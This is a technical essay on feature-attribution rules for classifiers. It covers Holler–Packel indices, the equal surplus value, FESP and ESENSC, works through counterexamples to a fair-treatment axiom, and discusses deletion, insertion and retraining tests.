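The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices come from the study of voting. Both consider only minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left. The Holler–Packel index counts how many of these coalitions contain each voter and scales the counts to add up to 1. The Deegan–Packel index gives each of these coalitions an equal share of the total and divides that share equally among the coalition's members.

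The same calculation applies to a classifier that checks five yes-or-no findings with weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, and returns "positive" when the weights of those present reach 51. For an input with all five findings, a set is sufficient if its members guarantee "positive" even when the others are absent. There are five minimal sufficient sets:

- 35 and 20
- 35 and two of the 15s, which can happen in three ways
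- 20 and all three 15s

| Finding | Minimal sets that contain it | Shapley value | Deegan–Packel | Holler–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 4/15 ≈ 0.267 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 2/15 ≈ 0.133 |
| 15 (each) | 3 | 0.117 | 0.183 | 3/15 = 0.200 |

The finding with weight 20 is more relevant than any of the 15s, because it has more weight and, unlike a single 15, reaches the threshold together with the 35. Yet both indices give it less credit. If the 20 replaces one 15 in the set of 35, 15 and 15, the other 15 is no longer necessary, so the new set is not minimal. A stronger feature needs fewer other features to reach the threshold, which can reduce the number of minimal sets that contain it.

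The economist Manfred Holler justified counting coalitions by treating a coalition's success as a public good, which every member enjoys in full. In his view, coalitions with superfluous members succeed partly by luck and should not count towards anyone's power. He knew that the index could give a more relevant member less credit, and *The cost of getting local monotonicity* notes that one can regard this as a serious flaw or as an advantage.

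In machine learning, the idea appears in logic-based explanation, a field concerned with guarantees about a model's output. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) describes the field's central concept, the abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Formal feature attribution scores a feature by the proportion of these explanations that contain it. For the classifier above, the scores would be 80% for the 35, 40% for the 20 and 60% for each 15, the same ranking as under Holler–Packel.

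Each percentage is the probability that a feature appears in a minimal explanation picked at random. The percentages depend only on sets with a proven guarantee, which matters when a wrong explanation could be dangerous. But a reader who takes the ranking as an order of influence will conclude that the 20 has the least influence.

Huang and colleagues have a different objection, that sets without a full guarantee count for nothing even though some come much closer to one than others. They judge a set by how many adversarial examples it excludes. An adversarial example is an altered input that changes the prediction while changing as few features as possible. If adding i to a set excludes more of these inputs than adding j, they consider i more important with respect to that set. This comparison defines the relevance order, with the number of excluded inputs as the score.

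In their example with three features, each altered input that changes the prediction changes two features. One changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. Keeping either feature of a pair at its original value excludes that pair's altered inputs. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the three pairs, and counting them gives all three features the same score. Huang and colleagues instead apply the Shapley value to the number of excluded inputs, which divides each pair's inputs equally between its two features. Up to a constant factor, feature 3 gets 3, feature 1 gets 2.5 and feature 2 gets 1.5. They also propose a Banzhaf version, and both versions satisfy fair treatment for this value function.

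## The equal surplus value and FESP

The Owen value and Integrated Gradients save computation but can give the more relevant of two features less credit. The equal surplus value (ES) and FESP, which Condevaux and colleagues presented as fair, need fewer model runs than either.

Each score v(S) takes one run of the classifier, so the number of runs a rule needs depends on how many coalitions it uses. ES uses each feature alone, the full input and the blank input, which takes n + 2 runs. FESP also uses the n inputs with one feature masked. It needs 2n + 1 runs when the blank input's score is fixed at 0.

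| Features | ES | FESP | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 12 | 21 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 52 | 101 | about 10¹⁵ |

At a thousand runs per second, computing the exact Shapley values of a 50-word review would take more than 35,000 years, while computing FESP would take a tenth of a second.

Most users estimate the Shapley value from a sample of coalitions. Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*, object that such estimates can be unstable, usually need tuning, and do not necessarily satisfy the axioms of the value they approximate. Suppose that either "superb" or "brilliant" alone raises a score from 0 to 0.8, and adding the other changes nothing. An estimate that adds the words in only one order gives 0.8 to the first word and 0 to the second, although the two are interchangeable. ES and FESP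 involve no sampling, so the same scores always give the same credits.

### The two formulas

The formula for ES is

ESᵢ(v) = v({i}) + [ v(N) − Σ over k of v({k}) ] / n

In the review "truly moving film", the words score 0.1, 0.4 and 0 individually, and the full review scores 0.8, which leaves a surplus of 0.3. The equal surplus value (ES) divides this surplus equally, adding 0.1 to each word's score, so the credits are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Because every word gets the same share, ES ranks the words by their individual scores and always satisfies fair treatment.

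FESP combines a feature's score alone with the score of the input that lacks only that feature:

FESPᵢ(v) = w · v({i}) − (1 − w) · v(N∖{i})

The number w is the same for all features, and efficiency determines it. Let A be the sum of the scores v({k}) and B the sum of the scores v(N∖{k}). The credits add up to w · A − (1 − w) · B. Setting this equal to v(N) and solving for w gives

w = [ v(N) + B ] / [ A + B ]

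For the review, A = 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5 and B = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.3, so w = 2.1/1.8 = 7/6.

- truly: 7/6 · 0.1 + 1/6 · 0.5 = 0.20
- moving: 7/6 · 0.4 + 1/6 · 0.1 ≈ 0.48
- film: 7/6 · 0 + 1/6 · 0.7 ≈ 0.12

The minus sign has become a plus because w is greater than 1. FESP therefore gives a word more credit when the review scores higher without it. All the credit for "film" comes from the 0.7 that "truly moving" scores without it.

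FESP is also a mixture of two simpler rules, ES and ENSC (egalitarian non-separable contribution). ENSC gives each feature its occlusion credit plus an equal share of the remainder. Mixing ES and ENSC in the proportions w and 1 − w gives w · v({i}) − (1 − w) · v(N∖{i}) plus a constant that is the same for every feature. FESP has the same form, and both it and the mixture add up to v(N), so their constants must be equal.

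With three features, the Shapley value lies exactly halfway between ES and ENSC. In the review, w is 7/6, which puts FESP on the far side of ES from ENSC. FESP is therefore further from the Shapley value than ES is here, even though FESP uses more scores.

### When FESP satisfies fair treatment

Subtracting one FESP credit from another gives

FESPᵢ(v) − FESPⱼ(v) = w · [ v({i}) − v({j}) ] + (1 − w) · [ v(N∖{j}) − v(N∖{i}) ]

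If i is at least as relevant as j, neither bracket is negative. The bracket with the single scores compares i and j when each joins the empty coalition. The other bracket compares them when each joins all the features other than i and j, since adding i to those features gives N∖{j}. FESP therefore satisfies fair treatment whenever w lies between 0 and 1.

If no score is negative, w is not negative, and it is at most 1 exactly when v(N) ≤ A. This condition holds when features mostly duplicate each other, as "superb" and "brilliant" do, but fails when they mostly reinforce each other. It fails for the review "truly moving film", where v(N) is 0.8 and A is 0.5. FESP still ranks the three words correctly, because a w above 1 reverses a pair only if (w − 1) times the last bracket outweighs w times the first.

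Liu and colleagues list fair treatment among the properties of FESP without mentioning a limit on w. A small example refutes the unconditional claim. Let three features score 0.1 each alone, and let

v({1,2}) = 0.3, v({1,3}) = 0.6, v({2,3}) = 0.2, v(N) = 0.9

All three features have the same value alone, so the relevance order depends on the pairs. Feature 1 adds more than feature 2 when added to feature 3, and more than feature 3 when added to feature 2. Feature 3 adds more than feature 2 when added to feature 1. The order from most to least relevant is therefore 1, 3, 2. Here A = 0.3 and B = 1.1, so w = 2.0/1.4 = 10/7.

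| Feature | Shapley value | ES | FESP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

FESP reverses the entire order. The single-feature scores contribute the same amount to each feature's credit, and the rest is 3/7 of the score of the other two features together. Feature 2 gets the most credit because the pair without it has the highest score. The scores are ordinary, since adding a feature always raises them.

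The review "top notch film" is a more extreme case. Suppose "top" and "notch" score 0.4 together and 0 separately, and "film" is a null feature. Then A = 0, B = 0.4 and w = 2. FESP gives "film" 0.4 and the other two words 0. The same happens with every piece u_T where T has at least two features but not all of them. No feature scores alone, and removing any member of T brings the score to zero, so the members get nothing and the null features share all the credit. If T contains every feature, A + B is zero and FESP is undefined.

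These pieces also show that FESP is not linear. The review "truly moving film" is the sum of 0.1 · u(truly), 0.4 · u(moving), 0.2 · u(truly, moving) and 0.1 · u(moving, film). FESP gives the two single-word pieces to their own words, the 0.2 from u(truly, moving) to "film" and the 0.1 from u(moving, film) to "truly". If FESP were linear, the credits for the whole review would add up to 0.20 for "truly", 0.40 for "moving" and 0.20 for "film". They are actually 0.20, 0.48 and 0.12, because w depends on the scores and differs between the sum and its parts. The sign test for ESL values therefore cannot determine whether FESP is fair.

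Negative scores can also make w negative. For "not boring, funny", A and B are both −0.1 and v(N) is 0.4, so w = −1.5. FESP then gives 1.20 to "boring", 0.15 to "not" and −0.95 to "funny", while the Shapley credits all lie between 0.08 and 0.18. The FESP credits still satisfy fair treatment because no two words of that review are comparable. They are so large because A + B, the denominator of w, is close to zero.

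The result depends heavily on whether the user subtracts the baseline. The scores of "not boring, funny" are measured from a blank-text probability of 0.5. With the raw probabilities, A and B are both 1.4, v(N) is 0.9 and w is about 0.82. "Funny" gets 0.53, "not" gets 0.24 and "boring" gets 0.13, so "boring" falls from first to last. The ES ranking is the same either way, because subtracting a constant from all the single scores does not change their order.

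Raw probabilities usually keep w in the safe range because they are never negative and because every single-word score includes the blank text's probability p, which raises A. For a text of n words, w is at most 1 as long as v(N) − A, measured from the baseline, is no more than (n − 1) · p. For "Top notch film", p must be at least 0.2, but for a text of 50 words with the same scores, the minimum is below 0.01. The drawback of using raw probabilities is that FESP divides all of v(N) among the words, including the part that a blank text would have scored.

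The counterexamples therefore refute the claim for the formula as Liu and colleagues give it when the value function is unrestricted, but they do not refute a theorem restricted to value functions with w between 0 and 1. Condevaux and colleagues' original claim needs that restriction or a similar one to cover fair treatment.

Capping w at 1 does not work, because only one value of w makes the credits add up to v(N). A user could instead fix w in advance at any value from 0 to 1 and share the remainder equally. This gives a fixed mixture of ES and ENSC. The mixture is an ESL value with no negative weights, so it satisfies fair treatment for every value function. It needs almost the same runs as FESP.

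### Credit for null features

Under ES, a null feature gets only its share of the remainder, (v(N) − A)/n. Under FESP, it gets (w − 1) · v(N), because it scores 0 alone and the input scores v(N) without it. Substituting the formula for w turns this into

(v(N) − A) · v(N) / (A + B)

When v(N) and A + B are both positive, the two credits have the same sign, and both are zero only if the single scores add up to the full score. Null features receive positive credit when the other features reinforce each other and negative credit when the others overlap.

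In the five-word review, any one of "superb", "brilliant" and "wonderful" brings the score to 0.8, "funny" adds 0.04 and "film" adds nothing. A is therefore 2.44 and B is 4.16, so w is about 0.76. FESP gives "superb", "brilliant" and "wonderful" 0.40 each, "funny" −0.16 and "film" −0.20, compared with −0.32 for "film" under ES. FESP therefore ranks all the words correctly, as proved for w between 0 and 1.

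### ESENSC and its exact definition

To avoid crediting null features, Hiraki and colleagues start from the equal mixture of ES and ENSC and change only who shares the remainder. They call a feature boundary-active if adding it to the blank input changes the score or removing it from the full input does. For each feature, let

mᵢ = ½ · [ v({i}) + v(N) − v(N∖{i}) ]

which is the average of its score alone and its occlusion credit. ESENSC then gives

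- mᵢ + [ v(N) − Σ over active k of mₖ ] / a to each active feature, where a is the number of active features
- 0 to every other feature

A null feature is never active, so it always gets zero credit. Among all efficient credits that give inactive features zero, these are closest to the numbers mᵢ in squared distance.

In "truly moving film", the averages are 0.20, 0.55 and 0.05. They add up to 0.8, so there is no remainder and ESENSC equals the Shapley value. Hiraki and colleagues prove that the two rules agree whenever the value function contains only pieces of one or two features. Each feature in a pair gets none of the joint score when scored alone and all of it when scored by occlusion, so the average is half, which is its Shapley share. If every feature is active, the two rules also agree on the piece that contains all n features. The gap between them is then at most half the total absolute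 size of the pieces with 3 to n − 1 features.

Larger pieces are also where ESENSC can violate fair treatment, as with "funny" and "film" in the five-word review. The table below traces the calculation for a similar case, in which features 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable and score 1 whether alone or together, feature 4 adds 0.05 to every coalition, and feature 5 is null, so the full score is 1.05.

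| Feature | Score alone | Occlusion credit | Average | ESENSC | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.075 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages add up to 1.55, which is 0.5 too much. Each of the four active features loses 0.125, which puts feature 4 below feature 5.

ESENSC gives any two active features the same share of the remainder, so the gap between their credits is half the difference between their scores alone plus half the difference between their occlusion credits. If one feature is at least as relevant as the other, both differences are zero or in its favor, and it receives at least as much credit. A violation of fair treatment therefore requires one active and one inactive feature. ESENSC satisfies the axiom when all features are active or the remainder is zero.

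Even then, it can give negative credit to a feature that never lowers the score. In a four-feature example by Hiraki and colleagues, every coalition that contains feature 1 scores 0.1, except the full input, which scores 1. Features 2, 3 and 4 together also score 1, and all other coalitions score 0. All four features are active. Feature 1 gets −0.05 under ESENSC and 0.075 under the Shapley value.

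A feature can also be inactive without being null. Suppose "superb" and "brilliant" score 0.4 each alone and 0.8 together, and "truly" adds 0.2 next to exactly one of them but nothing to a blank review or to both. Because "truly" has no effect in those last two cases, ESENSC gives it zero, while its Shapley value is about 0.07. The zero satisfies the weak axiom but violates the strict one if the review also contains a null word. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underrepresent interactions that appear only in middle-sized coalitions.

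When there are n ≥ 4 features, ESENSC is provably the only rule that satisfies five axioms. The first two are efficiency and the null-feature axiom. The third makes the credit gap between two active features depend only on the differences that define their relevance order, as long as the set of active features stays the same. The fourth requires the members of each pair to share their joint score equally when there are no larger pieces. The fifth allows at most 2n + 2 scores to affect the credits. ESENSC violates fair treatment in the five-feature example, so no rule for five features can satisfy all five axioms and fair treatment. Adding null features to the example extends this result to any larger number of features. The Shapley value satisfies every condition except the limit on the number of scores.

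Dividing v(N) in proportion to the features' individual scores also gives null features zero credit and takes little computation. This works badly when positive and negative scores mix. In the two-word review "not boring", "not" scores −0.1, "boring" scores −0.3 and the two together score 0.2. The individual scores total −0.4, and "boring" accounts for three quarters of that, so it gets 0.15 while "not" gets 0.05. With only two words, the one with the higher individual score is more relevant. That word is "not", so the proportional rule violates fair treatment.

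Hiraki and colleagues call this the order-reversal problem and propose a rule that avoids it. When the sum of the single scores and the full score v(N) have opposite signs, the rule gives each feature a share of v(N) proportional to v(N) minus the other features' single scores. For "not boring", these amounts are 0.5 for "not" and 0.3 for "boring", so "not" gets 0.125 and "boring" gets 0.075. The corrected rule always follows the order of the single scores, so it satisfies fair treatment, but when the correction applies, it can credit null features again.

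No efficient rule can both follow the order of the single scores and always give null features zero credit. If a null word, "film", is added to "not boring", it scores 0 alone, more than either of the other words, so it would need the highest credit. But if its credit is zero, no word can have positive credit, and the credits cannot sum to 0.2. Fair treatment avoids this conflict because it compares features in all coalitions. "Film" scores higher than "not" when each is alone but lower when each is paired with "boring", so the axiom does not rank the two.

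### Agreement with the Shapley value on tabular data

Hiraki and colleagues compared the rules that need little computation with exact Shapley values on two data sets. California Housing comes from the 1990 US census and has eight original features, which they extended to as many as 16. HELOC is a set of credit records, and they used 6 to 16 of its 22 features to predict a risk score. They took the first 1,000 records of each data set, trained the models on 80% of them and explained the predictions for the other 200. They used a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on both data sets, and also a random forest on HELOC.

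They measured agreement with the Shapley values in two ways. The normalised attribution distance adds up the absolute differences between a rule's credits and the Shapley values over all features and predictions, then divides by the total absolute change from the baseline. For the single review "truly moving film", it would be 0.125 for ES, 0.167 for FESP and 0 for ESENSC. The mean rank correlation compares the rule's ranking of the features with the Shapley ranking for each prediction and averages the results. All three rules would score 1 on the review, because they rank its words in the same order as the Shapley values do.

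The published graphs show small distances for ESENSC on both data sets. On HELOC, Hiraki and colleagues describe its rank correlation as "remarkably close to 1". ESENSC generally came closer to the exact values than the sampling methods. KernelSHAP deviated most among the methods tested with the neural network on California Housing, though it was compared on a limited number of runs. The proportional rules were unstable because their scaling factor becomes very large when the single scores nearly cancel. For example, with single scores of 10 and −9 and a full score of 15, they give credits of 150 and −135. On larger inputs, with up to 512 features, the running time of the fast rules grew roughly in proportion to the number of features.

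These averages are weak evidence of whether a rule satisfies fair treatment. A rule can match the Shapley ranking on nearly every prediction and still reverse a comparable pair on a few. Some disagreements with that ranking don't violate the axiom, because they involve pairs it leaves unordered.

Liu and colleagues tested ES and FESP on a different value function. Their v(S) is the performance of a model retrained on only the features in S, so the credits describe a whole data set instead of one prediction. They used three data sets:

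- UCS: 437 samples with 15 features, used to predict the compressive strength of a material made with mine tailings
- Adult Income: 30,718 people with 11 features, used to predict whether income exceeds $50,000
- Crime: 2,215 US communities with 121 features, used to predict the rate of violent crime

The models were LightGBM, which also combines decision trees, and TabM, a neural network for tables. On UCS with LightGBM, the published ES and FESP rankings each have a rank correlation of about 0.96 with the exact Shapley ranking. With TabM, ES and FESP rank the features identically, and their correlation with the Shapley ranking is about 0.89. The largest disagreement under TabM is over a feature that the Shapley value ranks fifth and ES and FESP rank eleventh.

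Liu and colleagues judged the rankings by removing features from the top down and retraining the model after each removal. Their weighted slope score adds up the drops in performance, multiplying each drop by 0.8 raised to the number of features already removed. A high score means the features ranked first contribute most to the model's performance.

| Data set and model | ES | FESP | Exact Shapley value |
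|---|---|---|---|
| UCS, LightGBM | 0.352 | 0.424 | 0.532 |
| UCS, TabM | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.491 |
| Adult Income, LightGBM | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Adult Income, TabM | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Crime, LightGBM | 0.171 | 0.172 | too costly |
| Crime, TabM | 0.232 | 0.232 | too costly |

FESP scores at least as high as ES in every row, but both score below the exact Shapley value wherever it was available. The gap on UCS is large despite the high rank correlation, because the score depends mostly on the first few places. Under LightGBM, the Shapley value ranks the material's curing age first, while ES ranks it third, behind water and superplasticizer. FESP moves age up to second and otherwise keeps the ES order, which accounts for the whole rise in score from 0.352 to 0.424. The formula implies that the model's R² (the share of variation it explains) is about 0.45 lower without water and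 age than without water and superplasticizer.

On UCS with TabM, ES took about 6 seconds and FESP 12, while computing the exact Shapley value took more than three hours. On Crime with TabM, ES took about one minute and FESP two. Both scored 0.232 on Crime, well above KernelSHAP's 0.159 and close to the best result in the comparison, 0.241, which Liu and colleagues' own sampling method reached after 28 minutes.

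## Image and text classification: the reasons for the axiom and the experiments

For images and texts, a user usually sees the explanation as a heat map over the picture or as highlighted words. The case for fair treatment starts from how people read these displays:

- People read heat maps and highlighted words as rankings.
- If one feature scores at least as high as another in every masking comparison, a ranking that puts it lower is wrong about the model.
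- A method should never produce a ranking that is wrong in this way.

### Order and amounts

Marking the three most important words in a review requires only a ranking of the words. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, 2025) describes attribution maps as tools for finding which parts of an input were "most influential", which is also a matter of ranking. Liu and colleagues need only the ranking, so they skip the step that would make their estimated credits add up to v(N). That step would add the same amount to every credit, which wouldn't change the ranking.

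Other uses require the amount of credit each feature receives, not just the ranking. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cow". One region shows the cow and adds 0.30 to the score of every coalition it joins, while ten regions of grass add 0.05 each. The cow region ranks first, but the grass accounts for 0.50 of the total score of 0.80. The ranking alone would mislead a user who wants to know whether the classifier relies on the animal or on the background.

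The sign of a feature's credit can also matter. Doubling the Shapley value and subtracting equal division gives "film" −0.17, so a heat map with one colour for credit and another for blame would show the word as evidence against "positive". Fair treatment guarantees only the order of the features, so the argument covers only uses that depend on order.

### Why a reversed ranking is wrong

"Moving" scores higher than "film" both alone and next to "truly". A user who cares only about single words and one who cares only about nearly complete texts would therefore both rank "moving" above "film", as would anyone who averages the comparisons with nonnegative weights. But in "not boring, funny", "funny" scores higher than "not" when each stands alone and lower when each is next to "boring". The two users would then disagree, and each order would suit one of them.

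This reasoning also counts against some ties. Giving "moving" and "film" equal credit hides a difference that appears in every comparison, even though it reverses none of them. A reader who accepts the argument therefore has reason to want the strict axiom, which ES does not satisfy.

One objection is that a ranking can measure something other than a feature's relevance to the score. An asymmetric Shapley value can rank a cause by its effect before its consequences are known, and the Holler–Packel index ranks features by how many minimal sufficient sets contain them. A reversal is not a mistake if the user knows what the ranking measures. But a heat map looks the same in either case, and most readers will assume the brightest region matters most to the score.

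Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) raise a broader objection in *Beyond Shapley Values*, where they call it debatable whether the axioms behind the Shapley value are relevant to feature attribution at all. Linearity is easy to criticize on these grounds, because nobody who reads a heat map adds value functions together. The objection applies less to fair treatment, because readers do compare one feature with another, as the axiom does.

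### Whether a method must never reverse a pair

A user can't find the reversals by inspection, because checking a single pair of words in a 50-word review takes 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) comparisons. Even if a method rarely reverses comparable pairs, the user doesn't know which explanations are affected, so a proof that the method never reverses them has some value.

However, dividing credit equally among the words also provably satisfies the axiom, and it gives the user no information about them. A method that occasionally reverses the order of two features with nearly equal effects can be far more informative. ESENSC sometimes breaks the axiom to give null features zero credit with few model runs, and a user who mainly wants to rule out irrelevant words might reasonably accept that.

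A proof that a method satisfies the axiom also applies only to the method's formula. Khakzar (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, points out that a practical implementation can violate an axiom that the method has been proved to satisfy. For example, a sampled estimate of the Shapley value can rank the less relevant of two features higher. Requiring that a less relevant feature never receive more credit is therefore too strong as a condition that overrides all others, though it is sensible when it requires little sacrifice.

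### How deletion and insertion tests work

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by masking features. An insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores the features in order of credit, highest first. A deletion test starts from the full input and masks them in the same order. Both tests record the score after each step. With a good ranking, the insertion curve rises early and the deletion curve falls early. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, credit Samek and colleagues with formalising the deletion test in 2016, using the area over the curve to measure quality.

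The three words in the review "truly moving film" can be ranked in six ways. The table shows the sum of the scores after the first and second steps, because the scores at the start and end are the same for every ranking.

| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| moving, truly, film | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |
| moving, film, truly | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
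| truly, moving, film | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| film, moving, truly | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| truly, film, moving | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| film, truly, moving | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 |

The ranking that follows the relevance order does best in both the insertion and deletion tests. Suppose that i is at least as relevant as j but a ranking puts j first, perhaps with other features in between. In the insertion test, swapping the two changes only the coalitions that contained j but not i. Each goes from S∪{j} to S∪{i}, so its score cannot fall. In the deletion test, the features that remain change from S∪{i} to S∪{j}, so the score cannot rise. Correcting a reversed pair therefore never worsens either result.

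The proof requires the test and the relevance order to use the same value function, including the same masking. Suppose a method computes credits with grey masks but the test blurs the removed regions. One region could then score higher than another in every comparison with grey masks but lower in every comparison with blurring, and the test would favour the reversed ranking. Cai and colleagues warn of this kind of bias, because most attribution methods define credit relative to a particular baseline.

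### What the tests measure besides the order

Both tests also compare pairs that the relevance order leaves open, and for these pairs they can give a better score to a ranking that no fair method would produce. In the five-word review, any one of the synonyms "superb", "brilliant" and "wonderful" is enough for 0.8, and "funny" adds 0.04. The Shapley value ranks the three synonyms first, so the insertion scores after one, two, three and four words are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.84, a total of 3.24. Moving "funny" up to second place changes the scores to 0.80, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.84, a total of 3.32.

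"Superb" and "brilliant" are interchangeable, so a method that satisfies fair treatment must give them equal credit and cannot rank "funny" below "superb" but above "brilliant". That ranking still does better on the insertion test, because a second synonym adds nothing once the first is in place. The Shapley ranking does better on the deletion test, with a sum of 1.72 against 2.44, because the score stays high until all three synonyms are gone.

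In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, Sumiyasu (2024) ran insertion tests on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using only those the classifier had labelled correctly. With 4% of the patches visible, accuracy was 25% when the patches were selected using Shapley values and 90% when they were selected using a method based on interactions between patches. The gap is probably large because the second method selects patches that work well together. It is not evidence that the Shapley values put any comparable pair in the wrong order.

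One can even optimize the test score directly by searching for the sequence of masks that changes the prediction most. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang (2024), who did this and found sequences that score well without reflecting how the model behaves. The test measures how much a sequence of masks changes the prediction, which is related to the importance of single features but not the same.

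Masking also produces inputs unlike those the classifier was trained on. The score may drop sharply because a half-grey picture looks odd, not because the masked region is missing. If the credits are computed from the same masked pictures, the test can still show whether they match the value function, but not whether the value function describes the classifier's behaviour on ordinary pictures.

### Tests that retrain the model

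In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It masks the top-ranked features in every image of a data set, trains a new model on the altered images and measures that model's accuracy. The more accuracy drops, the better the attribution method scores. On this test, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

Cai and colleagues trace part of that result to features with negative credit. ROAR removes the features with the highest credit first, so those with negative credit stay until the end, and some of them show parts of the object itself. In an invented example, a classifier gives a masked picture raw scores of 1 for "kite" and 0 for "aeroplane", which it converts into a 73% probability of "kite". Adding a patch of the picture raises both raw scores to 1.5. The patch supports "kite" but supports "aeroplane" more, so the probability of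 "kite" falls to 50%. The patch should therefore get negative credit for the original prediction, but a new model can still learn to recognise kites from it.

A kite photograph with credits from Integrated Gradients illustrates the problem. ROAR leaves the lowest-ranked 10% of the features, and the kite is still visible in them. Retraining on the top-ranked 10% instead gave over 20% higher accuracy, which suggests that the credits had identified useful features. Removing features by the absolute value of their credit reduced accuracy to 6% below that of random removal.

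Cai and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the top-ranked features and retraining, which they call keep-and-retrain. In a variant, they freeze the hidden layers and adjust only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes makes this variant about 100 times faster. The variant also keeps the tested model closer to the model that the credits explain.

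Retraining is a problem for testing fair treatment because the test and the credits then use different value functions. Feature i can be at least as relevant as j to the original classifier but less useful to the retrained one. A method that orders the two correctly for the original classifier then scores worse than one that reverses them, so correcting a reversed pair no longer guarantees an equal or better score.

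Liu and colleagues' tests avoid this mismatch for the material-strength data (UCS) because the credits and the test both come from retrained models. The weighted slope score rises whenever performance after a removal falls, so ordering a comparable pair correctly cannot lower the score, except through random variation between training runs.

Rules that satisfy the strict axiom still get different scores. On UCS with LightGBM, the rule that weights coalitions in proportion to their size scores 0.528, close to the exact Shapley value's 0.532, but the rule that doubles the weight with each added feature scores only 0.459.

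With TabM, ShapG had the best score on UCS, 0.499, compared with 0.491 for the exact Shapley value. ShapG is an approximation that uses only features close to each other in a graph of correlations. If retraining on the same features always gives the same performance, ShapG's advantage must involve at least one pair of features that the relevance order does not rank, because reversing only ranked pairs could not have raised the score. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a method satisfies the axiom.

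### The image and text experiments of 2022

Condevaux and colleagues tested FESP and ES on image and text classification and concluded that both "produce better attribution maps compared to state-of-the-art approaches". Their abstract gives no figures, so readers cannot estimate the size of the advantage from it alone. It also does not name the data sets, the rival methods or the measure of quality.

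Fair treatment could not explain any advantage over exact Shapley values. If anything, the axiom would favour the Shapley value, which, unlike ES and FESP, satisfies even the strict version.

When Shapley values are estimated rather than computed exactly, some of the advantage of ES and FESP could come from avoiding the reversals that sampling causes. But sampling also adds noise to the order of incomparable pairs and to the amounts of credit, and an overall score does not separate these effects.

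The rules also use different coalitions. According to *FW-Shapley* (2025), the Shapley value's equal weighting of coalition sizes is not the best choice for feature attribution. A rule that puts more weight on the informative sizes could therefore produce better maps while satisfying the same axiom.

Deletion and insertion tests would give ES and FESP a further advantage. ES ranks features by the score each gets on its own, so its top feature gives the highest possible score at the first step of an insertion test. FESP uses these scores too, along with the scores for the full input with one feature masked, which the first step of a deletion test measures. The first few steps often matter most, because a good explanation should find the important features early. The Shapley value also depends on many coalitions that neither test measures.

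### A comparison that would isolate the axiom

Cai and colleagues describe a paradox. Judging an explanation requires knowing how the model works, but people want explanations because they lack that knowledge. Comparable pairs partly resolve this, since their correct order is known once all the coalitions have been scored. For a picture divided into ten regions, scoring them all takes only 1,024 model runs.

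An experiment could start from the exact Shapley values of such small inputs and prepare three versions of each explanation:

- the original credits
- the same credits with those of one comparable pair exchanged
- the same credits with those of one incomparable pair exchanged, chosen so that the gap between the two credits is about as large

All three versions contain the same numbers and the same total, so differences in sampling, efficiency or colour scale cannot affect the result. In "truly moving film", the second version would give 0.05 to "truly" and 0.20 to "film". The third version measures the harm from moving credits in general.

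Deletion and insertion tests would be of limited use here. If the test uses the same masks, swapping the credits of the comparable pair cannot improve the result, so only the size of the change is unknown. In the example, the swap lowers the insertion sum from 1.1 to 0.9.

A better measure would be whether people draw the right conclusions. Participants could see one version of the explanation, then two masked copies of the input that differ only in which of the two features is visible. They would say which copy the classifier scores higher. For a comparable pair, the correct answer is the same whatever else is visible, apart from ties. The results would support the axiom if exchanging the credits within comparable pairs caused clearly more errors than doing so within incomparable pairs. If participants made as many errors with the original credits as with the exchanged ones, they were probably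 not using the order of the credits, which would cast doubt on the claim that people read these displays as rankings.

### What people accept as fair

Studies with human participants have mostly tested instead whether people consider a division of money fair. *Blend-in fairness and equal split* (Dimitrov and Sun, 2025) summarises a 2022 experiment by de Clippel and Rozen that supported symmetry and additivity but not zero pay for null players, who received amounts significantly different from zero. The experiment's design ensured efficiency.

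Symmetry is fair treatment for equally relevant players, so evidence for it gives little support for fair treatment of players who differ in relevance. In a standard example that shows this, one person owns a right glove and two others own a left glove each. A matching pair is worth $12 and a single glove is worth nothing. The right-glove owner is the most relevant player because they add $12 when they join a left-glove owner, while the other left-glove owner would add nothing.

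| Rule | Right glove | Each left glove |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $8 | $2 |
| Halfway between the Shapley value and equal division | $6 | $3 |
| Equal division | $4 | $4 |
| Twice equal division minus the Shapley value | $0 | $6 |

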